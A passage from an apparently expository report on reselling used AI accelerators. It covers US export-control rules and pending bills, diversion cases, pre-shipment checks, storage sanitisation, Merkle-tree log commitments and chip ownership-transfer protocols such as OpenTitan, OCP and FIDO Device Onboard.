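The November rule affects far more resellers. It requires a licence when an exporter, re-exporter or transferor knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau. "Large" means a combined TPP above 12 million. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. The same calculation gives 2,404 A100s. The A100 cluster has 300 racks of 32 A100s each, so 76 racks would exceed the threshold.

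A seller can't work out the total from its own shipment. Under the rule, the total includes chips from every supplier across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them. The seller therefore needs to know what else the buyer runs and for whom.

This rule also covers second buyers more clearly than any licence condition does. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), switching to the restricted use later requires a licence whether or not the current holder took part in the original transaction. A data centre that bought A100s from a bankrupt data centre has the same obligation as one that bought them from Nvidia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the duties extend to companies outside the United States. BIS may find it hard to fine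 a small company in Jakarta, but it can add the company to its list of restricted firms and cut off the company's supply of new chips.

Anyone who ships covered chips without a licence must now tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use needs permission from BIS. Foreign resellers must also give this notice, so in principle each buyer abroad receives it from the previous one. Chips that left the United States before 19 November came without the notice, but their holders need the same permission for that change. National Law Review says that sellers are also expected to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers.

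Under the rule, sellers need no licence to ship to the five newly controlled countries if the recipient has an American headquarters or parent, but they must report these shipments every month. Each report covers the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product name, the TPP, the quantity and the date. National Law Review's summary of the required contents doesn't list serial numbers. BIS might therefore know that a company received 800 H100s in Johor in January but be unable to tell whether a particular H100 in a Chinese data centre was one of them.

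### A dispute about past use

BIS also maintains that sellers were already breaking the law when they exported chips to third countries to serve Chinese cloud customers. It relies on an October 2023 rule that barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the rule never expressly covered computing power as a service, and that many companies built data centres in Southeast Asia on the understanding that they could rent chips to Chinese customers. WilmerHale add that BIS itself had advised that a provider of computing capacity wasn't exporting anything to the user. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable.

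Suppose a broker buys used H100s from a Malaysian data centre that spent two years serving a Chinese company. If BIS is right and the exporter knew about that customer, the original export may have been a violation, and a broker who learns of it could fall under General Prohibition Ten. If BIS is wrong, there was no violation. The evidence is in the data centre's billing records, which the broker may never see. The law also discourages the broker from asking about former tenants, since the answers may provide the knowledge that makes the purchase illegal, but refusing to ask isn't safe either.

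Data centres that already provided the restricted access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Some may sell hardware instead. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so its details could still change.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would go further and require a way to check where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Under the committee's version, the commerce secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips and to decide how companies report unapproved movements of chips and changes of end user.

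The mechanism for checking a transfer doesn't have to be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, written assurances from companies and location signals. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee didn't require location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the secretary could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

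Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections would be "periodic" rather than random, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objection is sound. It also matters for resale, because an auditor who visits the approved site after a secret sale will find a chip missing, perhaps many months late, and won't know who has it.

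The bill would create duties on resale abroad as well as on first export. It covers chips that someone has "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", so a German dealer's sale to Malaysia would count, but a sale inside the United States would not. It has no obvious exception for old hardware. If the commerce secretary includes the A100, which lacks supported attestation, its sellers may have to rely on physical inventories. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the reporting duties would fall on chip manufacturers, who often don't know that a customer has sold its chips.

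The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances were good. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last of the congressional leaders involved had agreed to attach it, with few changes, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. The final text had not yet appeared.

The technical objections to the bill have also weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him that they could do the tracking. Foster has no written confirmation, but Nvidia has since announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software,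 which can report where processors are. This condition applies to Nvidia's own customers, so a company that buys their old chips from a broker may not have agreed to it.

The same defence bill is due to include the AI Overwatch Act. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes an earlier version that would require licences for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of certain chips, so it too would cover resale abroad. Eastland reports that the current version is meant to stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months.

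The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would instead pay informers. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives. It isn't among the three measures that Eastland names as part of the defence bill. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, people whose original information leads to a successful case could receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports, and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. Employers couldn't dismiss or harass staff for reporting violations lawfully.

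This bill puts no new duties on resellers, but it could still change their behaviour, because a warehouse worker who notices that the address on a crate doesn't match the invoice would have a financial reason to report it. Informers may be particularly useful in the second-hand market, where the manufacturer has lost track of the chips and a few employees may be the only people who know where they went.

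### Prosecutions and the records that failed

Diversion is the movement of a controlled accelerator to a holder, place or use that its authorisation does not cover. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), citing the American broadcaster NBC, values the servers and technology at $2.5 billion. ZDNet Korea identifies one of the accused as a co-founder of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In a separate case from November 2025, prosecutors allege that smugglers sent chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. A court may reject these accusations.

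According to Sputnik, the Justice Department has described a common pattern in such cases, in which an American supplier sells AI chips to one company and the chips then go on to China. Where this happened, the unreliable record was probably the one naming the final user and destination. A seller who had listed China as the destination would have needed a licence. The chips themselves could be genuine, with correct labels and valid identity certificates.

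A cryptographic identity check at the seller's warehouse wouldn't expose this kind of diversion, because a diverted H100 would pass there and again in Shenzhen. The check becomes useful when someone has a list of the chips sold to a particular site and requires each one to respond from that site. If 300 out of 800 don't respond, the buyer needs to explain why.

False labels are easier to expose. If a smuggler relabels a controlled accelerator as an ordinary component, an inspector can identify it by requesting an attestation, provided that the chip supports attestation and the inspector has a suitable server.

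A dishonest holder can also deceive an inspector who only counts machines and reads stickers, by replacing the missing servers with similar-looking equipment. Attestation would expose the substitutes, but the inspector would again need the list of keys from the original sale. The monthly reports under the November rule don't appear to include that list.

Sellers could help later investigators a good deal, at little cost, by recording every chip's serial number and identity certificate when they ship it. These records wouldn't prove that the buyer told the truth about the destination. But if a chip turned up in the wrong country, an investigator could trace it to a particular sale and start asking questions there.

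### Checks before shipping

A seller of used accelerators who wants to follow American law in December 2026 should complete these checks:

1. **Identify the chips.** List each one by model and serial number, and save its identity certificate if it has one. Compare the list with the actual hardware, not just with the chassis numbers of the servers.
2. **Look into their past.** Ask the previous holder for invoices, licences, destination control statements and any notice about changes of use. Find out whether the chips served customers from embargoed countries, and take legal advice if they did.
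3. **Classify them.** Calculate the TPP and confirm the control class, without assuming that an old chip has become exempt.
4. **Establish the real destination and user.** A freight company's address isn't enough. If the buyer is a broker, find out who will run the machines and where.
5. **Check who owns the buyer.** Trace the buyer and the end user to their ultimate parents and screen all of them against the American lists of restricted parties. A Federal Register (2025) notice suspended a rule extending some of these restrictions to affiliates of listed companies until 9 November 2026, so confirm whether it now applies.
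6. **Ask about the data centre's customers.** Obtain its procedures for checking them and the total TPP it provides to companies from embargoed countries across all linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a seller whose customer withholds this information is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Don't ship until the buyer answers.
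7. **Get the licence, if the sale needs one.** For a sale from the United States to China, arrange the laboratory test as well. For a sale to an American company in one of the five newly controlled countries, prepare the monthly report.
8. **Send the warnings with the goods.** Put the destination control statement on the invoice, and give the buyer written notice that a later change to the restricted use needs permission from BIS. BIS lists the electronic export filing at the same stage.
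9. **Keep the file for as long as the chips are likely to be in use.** The EAR's usual retention period is five years, so an exporter who shipped A100s in 2020 may already have destroyed the records lawfully, while CoreWeave has A100s under contract into 2029.

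## Erasing the seller's data without losing the evidence others need

The export file is normally in the seller's office, so it survives when the machines are wiped, but many other records don't. Event logs and monitoring files are often on the same disks as customers' data, so a seller who thoroughly erases those disks loses the logs and monitoring files too.

### What a server keeps without power

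A training server's solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory, can hold datasets, copies of a model's weights, passwords and the operator's monitoring files. Sellers know about the drives but may overlook the small memories elsewhere in the machine. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* (2021) lists them for the PowerEdge XE8545, a server that Dell sold with A100s. These are the ones that matter most for a resale:

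| Part | What it keeps when the power is off |
|---|---|
| Motherboard | Start-up firmware and the password for its settings |
| Management controller | Firmware and diagnostic software, in 8 GB of flash |
| Front panel | The server's service tag and a copy of its event logs |
| Disk controller | Its configuration, and any disk data it saved during a power failure |
| Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip | Encryption keys |
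| Built-in network card | Firmware |

The disk controller has 8 GB of flash for that saved data, so fragments of a customer's files could remain after the seller removes every disk. The front panel's copy of the event logs could also survive a reset of the management controller. The seller must also delete the management controller's user accounts and network addresses, and restore the default settings of any add-on network cards. Dell's list leaves out optional parts, so the seller has to ask about those separately.

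An A100 or H100 keeps its working data in a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge and loses it after the power is cut, usually within seconds or minutes at room temperature. Unplugging the server therefore removes model weights and customers' data from the accelerators, while restarting it without cutting the power is less certain to do so. The firmware, serial number and error records stay on the GPU's board.

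Nvidia's *Media Retention Services* (2020) let owners of its DGX A100 servers keep faulty parts that they would otherwise have to return, because "system memory" might retain sensitive data. Nvidia's wording doesn't distinguish DRAM from flash, so it is poor evidence that GPU memory retains data after being unplugged. A part that the customer keeps never reaches Nvidia's repair department, so the chain of custody has a gap unless the customer records what happened to the part.

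Erasing a password or access key from the server doesn't cancel it on the storage service or company network that accepts it, so the seller has to revoke it there too. When handing over control, the current owner also has to remove any owner keys with special commands.

### Clear, purge and destroy

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines three levels of sanitisation, which means making an earlier owner's data unrecoverable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft in July 2025 and the final text in September. In the draft, clearing a drive means overwriting everything a user can reach, or resetting the device if overwriting is impossible. This stops someone who reads the drive in the ordinary way. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, while leaving the drive potentially reusable. Destroying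 gives the same protection but leaves the drive unable to store data again.

A seller of AI servers will usually want to purge the drives, because clearing works badly on flash. A drive with 1,024 GB of flash may offer its user only 900 GB and reserve the other 124 GB to replace worn-out cells. The drive moves data around internally, so old files can end up in the reserve, where ordinary overwriting doesn't reach them. Repeated overwriting doesn't help, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the old practice of making many passes. The seller should use the drive's own sanitising command, which requires some trust in the manufacturer. NIST now refers organisations to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for the details of each technique. Nvidia publishes a deletion procedure for the drives in its DGX B200 servers, which it describes as more secure than deleting files or reformatting.

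Cryptographic erase purges a drive in a fraction of a second. If the drive has encrypted everything since its first use, the seller only needs to destroy the key to make the data unreadable. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against this method if someone turned on encryption after storing sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether that happened. They also warn about copies of the key in a backup or with a third party, because anyone who finds one can read the drive again.

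The warning about copies also applies when a seller wants to preserve evidence. If the seller gave the disk's encryption key to a trusted third party so that investigators could read the old logs later, customers' files would remain readable too, and the seller could no longer honestly certify the erasure. The seller instead needs to copy the logs off the disk and encrypt them with a separate key.

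Erasing only the secret parts of a drive can work if the drive encrypts different areas with different keys. But software may have written customers' data outside its intended area, and Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer to sanitise the whole device whenever possible. The seller should therefore copy the evidence elsewhere and then wipe the whole drive.

After the erasure, the seller completes a certificate for each piece of storage. In the draft, a full certificate has at least:

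- the manufacturer, model, serial number and any property number;
- the type of medium and the computer or user it came from;
- the method and technique, the tool and its version, and how somebody verified the result;
- the destination, if known;
- the name, position, contact details and signature of the person who checked the work, with the date and place.

The certificate is useful custody evidence because it connects a numbered part with a place, a date and perhaps a next holder. The part is usually a disk, though, and the minimum fields don't include the accelerators in the same server or the records the seller saved before the erasure. A seller can easily add the GPUs' serial numbers and a hash of the saved records. Certificates still can't show that the seller found every drive, so Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend tracking storage from its arrival.

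### A drive that attests to its own erasure

A certificate is a person's claim, and cloud companies often want stronger evidence. Cloud providers destroy used drives by default because they don't trust the alternatives, according to the Open Compute Project (OCP, 2025), whose members share hardware designs. This also destroys any usage records on the drives. OCP designed LOCK, an extension of Caliptra, so that providers could safely reuse or sell drives instead. Microsoft developed it with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

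Every encryption key on a LOCK drive depends on a soft epoch key, which the drive stores in flash, and a hard epoch key, which it derives from a random seed in its fuses. Destroying either one makes all the data on the drive unreadable. For the strongest erasure, the drive wipes the soft epoch key and then blows every fuse that holds the seed, which leaves almost nothing for a laboratory to recover.

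To check the keys, the owner sends the drive a random number, as in other attestations. The drive replies with the state of both keys, the number of hard erasures left and a signed token containing the random number. LOCK itself determines the state of the hard key but relies on the drive's firmware for the state of the soft key, so the hard key's reported state is better evidence.

The seller should ship the drive in its erased state. The buyer can then check the erasure by sending the drive a fresh random number when it arrives, instead of relying on the seller's paperwork. If the seller installs new keys first, the drive will look much like one that nobody has erased, and the buyer will have to infer the erasure from the number of hard erasures left.

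A drive has between 4 and 16 seeds, and each works only once. When they run out, the owner can permanently switch the drive to a fixed seed, after which only the soft key can change. Four seeds are probably enough for several resales, but not for a hard erasure after every cloud tenant.

LOCK covers self-encrypting drives, not accelerators, and OCP noted in the specification that nobody had yet implemented the key-management firmware. A similar design for accelerators would be useful if the chip could sign a statement that it had erased the owner's settings and kept its error history.

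### Seller's secrets, device facts and owed evidence

Before erasing anything, the seller has to decide which records to save. Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise owners to consult the people responsible for privacy and record-keeping at this stage, so that the erasure doesn't destroy records that the organisation has to keep. For accelerators, sorting the records by who has a claim to them gives three classes:

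| Class | Examples | Who may erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's secrets | Customers' files, model weights, passwords, names of tenants and jobs | The seller, who may have promised customers to do so |
| Facts about the device | Serial number, identity certificate, firmware version, error counts, replaced memory rows | Nobody, while the device is in use |
| Evidence owed to a third party | Export records, documents under a court order, usage records that a licence or contract requires | The seller, once the duty ends or the third party releases it |

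Device facts, such as error counts, describe the chip and reveal little about the seller's business. A seller may still be tempted to clear the error counts, because a card with no recorded errors sells for more. The sale contract should forbid this.

In most sales today, the seller owes others little evidence. No general American rule appears to require the seller of an accelerator to hand over usage logs, and the five-year rule for export records covers paperwork about transactions. But under the EAR, once an agency has asked for a record, the holder needs the agency's written permission to destroy it, even if the five years are over.

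Some records, such as detailed usage logs, contain both data the seller needs to erase and evidence others need. The seller can split some of these records, for example by removing tenants' names and keeping the totals. If splitting a record would make it useless, it is better to deposit an encrypted copy with someone else and erase the original.

### The order of work

1. **Stop the workload.** Finish or cancel every job and disconnect customers, but leave the management network running.
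2. **Read out and sign the records.** Save the serial numbers, identity certificates, firmware versions, error counts, event logs and monitoring files. For an H100, add an attestation. Hash the files and sign the hashes with a key from another machine.
3. **Deposit them.** Encrypt the confidential files with a new key and send everything to the depositary, the organisation that will keep the copy.
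4. **Confirm the deposit.** The depositary recomputes the hashes and returns a signed receipt. The seller downloads a sample of the logs and opens them.
5. **Erase.** Purge the drives, reset the other parts and revoke the passwords and access keys.
6. **Certify.** Complete the certificates, include the accelerators' serial numbers and the hash of the deposit, and send the depositary a copy.

If the seller reads out the records while jobs are still running, the logs will miss the last jobs, and the error counts in the deposit may not match those on the chip. If the seller signs the files only after depositing them, nobody can rule out that they were changed in between. A firmware update before the readout replaces the old measurements, so an attestation can no longer show which firmware the seller had been using.

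The worst mistake is to erase the seller's data before uploading the evidence. In the A100 cluster, this would destroy the monitoring files and the controllers' lists of which GPU was in which slot, though the GPUs' boards would still have their serial numbers and records of memory repairs. Erasing after the upload but before the receipt arrives risks the same loss, because the upload may have failed.

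A less obvious way to lose the evidence is to erase the only copy of the deposit's decryption key. The depositary's receipt would still be correct because the hashes would match, but nobody could read the files. Opening a sample on another machine before erasing the disks would reveal the problem. Erasure certificates have to be signed last because a drive can fail halfway through erasure, and a technician who has already signed for it may not go back.

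### Proving that one log was among 9,600

Suppose the seller of the A100 cluster saved one log for each of its 9,600 accelerators. On the day of the sale, the seller can use a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, to fix the contents of all the logs by publishing a single value, without publishing the logs themselves.

SHA-256, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If there are four logs, the seller hashes each one to get A, B, C and D, then joins A and B and hashes the pair to get AB, and does the same with C and D to get CD. Hashing AB and CD together gives the root, which depends on every character of all four logs.

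Someone with the third log can supply D and AB to prove that the log was included. Without seeing the other three logs, a checker hashes the third log to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the published root.

A tree for 9,600 logs needs 14 levels of pairing, because 2¹³ is 8,192, which is too few places, and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The seller fills the 6,784 spare places with a fixed value. Each proof then contains one neighbouring hash per level:

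$$14 \times 32 = 448 \text{ bytes}$$

In outline, the checker computes

$$h_0 = H(0 \,\|\, r \,\|\, \text{log}), \qquad h_{i+1} = H(1 \,\|\, h_i \,\|\, s_i) \ \text{ or } \ H(1 \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, h_i)$$

and accepts the log if *h*₁₄ equals the root. Here *H* is the hash function, *s*ᵢ is the neighbouring hash at each level, and the log's position in the tree determines which of the two orders applies. The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a log.

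Each log has its own random number *r*, which stays with it. Without *r*, a buyer could work out the contents of a short, predictable log from the neighbouring accelerator by hashing guesses and comparing the results with the neighbour's hash in the proof.

At this scale the seller could simply publish all 9,600 hashes, about 307 kilobytes in total. With a tree, each buyer needs only the root and a proof small enough to fit in a printed QR code. The benefit grows with the number of chips, since a tree for a million logs needs only 20 hashes per proof.

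If the seller publishes the root somewhere with a reliable date, a valid proof shows that the log existed by then and hasn't been changed since. The proof doesn't show that the log was complete or true. The seller could have deleted six months of entries before hashing it, or copied a log from another machine. The seller could also have put two different logs for the same A100 in the tree, to show whichever is more convenient. Arranging the logs by serial number, with one position for each, would make such duplicates easier to catch, but an auditor would have to check the whole tree.

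Publishing a root every day while the machines are running would help more. A seller who wanted to hide a training run would then have to falsify the log the same day, before knowing what an investigator might ask years later. An A100 can't sign its own log, so the evidence would still depend on the operator recording that day's activity honestly. The log would also still need to be deposited, because nobody can reconstruct a lost log from its hash.

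### Who keeps the deposited logs

The seller could keep the logs most cheaply, but an investigator would then have to ask the seller for evidence against itself. The buyer should get the facts about the device but should not see information about the seller's customers. The buyer may also lose the file or not pass it on at the next resale.

The chip maker is a stronger candidate to keep the logs. Nvidia will probably outlast most of its customers, and it can match logs with serial numbers and identity certificates. But used chips compete with its new ones, and several large cloud companies that design rival accelerators would be reluctant to show Nvidia how they use its chips.

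A regulator has legal powers and no commercial interest in what the logs contain, but sellers would worry about leaks and about officials searching the logs for unrelated offences. A company in Kuala Lumpur, for example, is unlikely to volunteer its logs to BIS. Sellers would find a commercial depositary easier to accept. Software companies already deposit source code with such firms so that customers can get it if the supplier fails. However, somebody has to pay the depositary, and it can fail too.

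For most sales, the best arrangement is probably a commercial depositary that stores encrypted logs it can't read alone. The seller can split the decryption key into three shares, any two of which can reconstruct it, then keep one and give the others to the depositary and an independent trustee. An investigator with a court order could then open a log without the seller's cooperation. LOCK also lets several parties control access to a drive, but all of them have to agree, so a seller could block the investigation by refusing.

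As with export records, five years would be too short a retention period, because many chips stay in use for longer. A detailed log can leak for as long as it exists, which is a better reason to limit retention than the cost of storage. If monitoring software saves 100 bytes per accelerator every minute, 9,600 accelerators produce about 505 gigabytes a year, and six years of logs fit on one large hard disk. The depositary could keep device facts and monthly totals until the chip is scrapped, and destroy the key to the minute-by-minute logs earlier, unless an investigation is under way.

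### Insolvency and trade secrecy

An insolvent seller may never reach the second step in the order of work. The administrator has to raise money for creditors, and the accelerators are worth far more than the logs. Staff leave, the company stops paying for its cloud storage, and a lender repossesses racks without the monitoring files that describe them. American bankruptcy law generally lets a trustee abandon property that burdens the estate, which could include an archive with storage bills. It also generally lets the trustee reject contracts that both sides still have to perform, which could include a deposit agreement with yearly fees.

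The seller can reduce this risk by depositing logs regularly from the start, paying the fees in advance and giving the depositary ownership of its copy. The three-share key also helps, because the depositary and the trustee can still open the logs after the seller has gone. Lenders have a reason to make these deposits a condition of the loan, since a documented A100 should be easier to sell after a default.

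A solvent seller may refuse to deposit its logs, arguing that they contain trade secrets. This concern is legitimate when the logs show how many chips the company needed for a model or how often its jobs failed, but it is a stronger reason to encrypt the deposit than to refuse it. Sharing information under a duty of confidence doesn't normally end its trade secret protection, and the depositary couldn't read the encrypted logs anyway.

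If the seller still refuses, the buyer can ask for monthly chip-hours without names or job details, which would reveal much less and still show whether an accelerator was idle or busy. The seller could also publish a root and keep the logs, which would prevent later changes but not deletion. If the seller refuses this too, it can still hand over the device facts, and the buyer should note the dates that have no usage records.

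## Releasing a device and giving control to the new owner

If an accelerator ships with the seller's owner keys still installed, the chip will reject the buyer's firmware, and the seller could still sign firmware that the chip accepts. Wiping the server's drives doesn't remove these keys. The seller has to carry out an ownership transfer, the technical procedure that removes one owner's keys from a device and installs another's. This procedure is separate from the legal sale, so a company can own accelerators that it can't control, for example if the seller went bankrupt before carrying out the transfer.

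Three public designs transfer control in different ways. In OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, the seller signs a command that unlocks the chip so the next owner can take control. In the Open Compute Project's design, the seller returns the chip to an unclaimed state. In FIDO Device Onboard, each owner passes a signed file to the next while the device stays in its box. It is unclear which accelerators on the market, if any, let their owners use one of these procedures, so the procedures probably matter more for future resales than for the A100 cluster.

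### OpenTitan: unlock, deliver, activate

Under the draft procedure from OpenTitan, each owner has several key pairs. The owner key signs a configuration, a block of settings that lists the owner's other public keys, including those that check the owner's firmware. The unlock key releases the chip, and the activate key completes a takeover. An owner can keep the owner key offline, under the control of several people, and still have the other two at hand. A sale then takes five steps:

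1. The seller signs an unlock command containing the chip's identifier and a random number that the chip supplies. The command either opens the chip to any new owner or names one by including that owner's public key.
2. The chip restarts, checks the signature and opens a spare page of memory for a new configuration. The seller ships the chip.
3. The buyer writes a configuration with the buyer's own keys to that page and restarts the chip.
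4. The buyer loads firmware into the unused half of the chip's flash memory and tries to start it. If no valid firmware is there, the chip starts the seller's firmware instead, and the buyer can try again.
5. Once the new firmware works, the buyer signs an activation command. The chip overwrites the seller's configuration with the buyer's and locks itself.

The draft is inconsistent about whether activation erases the seller's old firmware. It lists erasing the half of the flash that holds this firmware among the effects of activation, but marks the option that requests the erasure as unimplemented. A cautious seller should therefore leave no secrets in the firmware it ships.

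If the seller releases the chip to any new owner, whoever unpacks it first can take control of it. The seller can prevent a thief from claiming the chip by naming the buyer's key in the release.

Naming the buyer also creates good custody evidence. The seller's signature covers the chip's identifier and the buyer's public key, and the buyer's activation command covers the same identifier. Together the two commands are close to a receipt signed by both parties. Someone would have to save them, because after activation the chip holds only the buyer's configuration. The commands contain no date or company name, so the parties would also have to record when they signed and whose keys they used.

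An owner who worries that the unlock key could be stolen can restrict that key to changes that keep the same owner. Before selling the device, the owner has to lift the restriction with a new configuration signed with the better-protected owner key.

### The Open Compute Project's design: two keys and four states

In Device Ownership Transfer, the OCP design by Nvidia engineers Hillier and Zhang, each owner has two key pairs and installs the public keys on the chip. The chip uses the signing key (formally, the code authentication key) to check the owner's signature on firmware. The lock key (the locking authorisation key) prevents anyone else from replacing the signing key. If the chip's vendor also signs the firmware, the chip requires both signatures.

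| State | Owner's keys on the chip | How the chip leaves this state |
|---|---|---|
| Unclaimed | None; any vendor keys check the firmware | Anyone installs a key |
| Volatile | Signing key, in temporary memory | The power goes off, or the owner locks the chip |
| Locked | Signing key and lock key, in lasting storage | The owner unlocks it, or the vendor overrides the lock |
| Disabled | Lock key only; vendor keys check the firmware | The owner unlocks it, or the vendor overrides the lock |

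To sell a locked chip, the seller requests a challenge from it, signs the challenge on a separate computer with the private half of the lock key, and sends the signature back to the chip. The chip checks the signature, erases the lock key and moves the signing key to temporary memory. When the seller cuts the power, the signing key is lost and the chip is unclaimed. The buyer can then install a signing key and, if ownership has to survive a power cut, lock the chip.

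The owner chooses the kind of challenge when locking the chip. It can be a random number, an identifier unique to the device, or a fixed value. With a fixed value, one signature could unlock every chip that has the same lock key. That would suit a company emptying a data centre, but a thief who copied the signature could unlock the company's other chips. Random numbers are safer and require a new signature for each chip.

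The Caliptra version stores the owner's keys without needing secure permanent memory. As CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains, the chip writes both public keys to a record in ordinary flash memory and seals the record with

$$K_n = \mathrm{KDF}(\text{root secret},\ n)$$

KDF is a function that derives one key from another, the root secret is unique to the chip, and *n* is the number of burned bits in a row of fuses. The chip is locked or disabled when *n* is odd, and unclaimed or volatile when *n* is even. Unlocking burns another fuse, which changes *n*. The old record then fails the check, so a former owner can't regain control by restoring a saved copy of it.

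### FIDO Device Onboard: a voucher that each owner signs

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard Specification* (2026) describes how a newly installed device comes under the control of its owner's management server, whereas the OpenTitan and OCP designs control whose firmware a chip will run. The Alliance, an industry group best known for its passwordless login standards, published version 2.0 of the specification in April. It developed the standard for connected devices such as sensors but considers it useful for other hardware.

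At the factory, the manufacturer stores a hash of its own public key in the device and creates an ownership voucher, a file that travels separately from the hardware. Each holder passes on the device by adding the next holder's public key and signing the addition. In outline, entry *i* is

$$E_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{i-1}\bigl(h(E_{i-1}),\ h(\text{device number and model}),\ \text{public key}_i\bigr)$$

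Here *h* is a hash, Signᵢ₋₁ is a signature by the previous holder, and *E*₀ is the voucher's header. If a manufacturer sells to a distributor, who sells to a retailer, who sells to a data centre, the voucher has three entries, and nobody has to switch on the device or open the box to add them.

When the data centre first powers up the device, the device finds the data centre's server and receives the voucher. It checks the manufacturer's key against the stored hash, then checks the signature on each entry in turn. The server has to prove that it holds the private key for the last entry or a certificate from that key's owner. If these checks pass, the server installs the data centre's own credentials.

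At this point the chain of custody starts again. The device gets a new number and a new stored hash, and keeps no record of its original number. The data centre can create a new voucher for a later resale, but that voucher has no entries, so it doesn't list the distributor or the retailer.

The FIDO Alliance deliberately limited the information in the voucher. The voucher is meant only to connect a device with its first operating owner, its entries contain keys without names, and companies can change their keys so that outsiders can't map the supply chain. This protects owners from attackers who want to learn where equipment ends up, but it also hides the information a regulator would need to follow a device from one data centre to the next.

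An investigator could still connect the old voucher to the new one if somebody kept both, because each voucher includes the device's certificate and the device's attestation key doesn't change when it enters service. The FIDO Alliance treats this matching as a privacy risk, but a custody register could use it. Voucher entries also have an optional field for supply-chain information, where holders could record names, dates or licence numbers. FIDO provides no encryption for that field, so companies may be reluctant to fill it in.

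### Trust on first use

The three designs ask different things of the seller:

| | OpenTitan, with a named buyer | OCP design | FIDO Device Onboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller signs | A command containing the buyer's public key | A challenge that doesn't mention a buyer | A voucher entry containing the buyer's public key |
| When the seller has to know the buyer | Before unlocking the chip | Never | Before signing over the voucher |
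| Signed link between seller and buyer | In the commands, if somebody saves them | None | In the voucher, which somebody has to save once the device enters service |

Earlier OCP proposals required one owner to authorise the next. Hillier and Zhang dropped this requirement because they found it impractical for companies with very large fleets, especially when those companies install or retire hardware.

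In a sale as large as that of the A100 cluster, the seller may not have a buyer yet when it shuts down the 9,600 accelerators. A broker might take the whole lot and divide it among 40 customers months later. If the seller had to sign over each chip to a named key, it would have to keep its signing system running until the last customer appeared, and somebody would have to power up the chips again for each sale. Under the OCP design, the seller can unlock all the chips in one week and has nothing further to do. CHIPS Alliance, in an article also called *Device Ownership Transfer*, likewise wants refurbished servers to change hands without any handshake between the old and new owners. The article promotes the group's own technology, but the practical argument is sound.

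The design therefore relies on trust on first use, accepting whoever first installs keys on an unclaimed device as its owner. In Caliptra, the command that installs a signing key needs no authentication. Locking needs a signature made with the new lock key, which shows only that the claimant holds the private half of that key. Hillier and Zhang accept that the wrong person might claim a chip first, and rely on attestation to reveal this and on recovery procedures to undo it.

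Every sale leaves a gap in custody between the seller's release of the device and the buyer's claim. If a seller in Frankfurt unlocks an accelerator in March and a buyer in Kuala Lumpur claims it in September, the chip has no record of who had it in between. It may have been stored in a warehouse, or used in a training cluster whose operator installed a volatile key every morning.

The seller and buyer can reduce the loss. Hillier and Zhang recommend that chip makers include the owner keys and the ownership state in attestations. If the seller saves an attestation just before unlocking the chip and the buyer saves one just after claiming it, an investigator at least knows when the gap began and ended. Parties who know each other can also sign a statement of transfer that includes the chip's device identity key. The OCP design allows all of this, but it removes the one step that would have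 produced the evidence automatically.

The usefulness of that evidence would have depended on who controlled the keys. A seller who wanted to divert accelerators could use OpenTitan's ownership transfer to name a shell company's key, and all the signatures would be valid. Owner-to-owner authorisation would mainly help honest sellers whose paperwork went missing, and help trace a diverted chip back to the last company that signed for it.

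### Resetting the minimum firmware version

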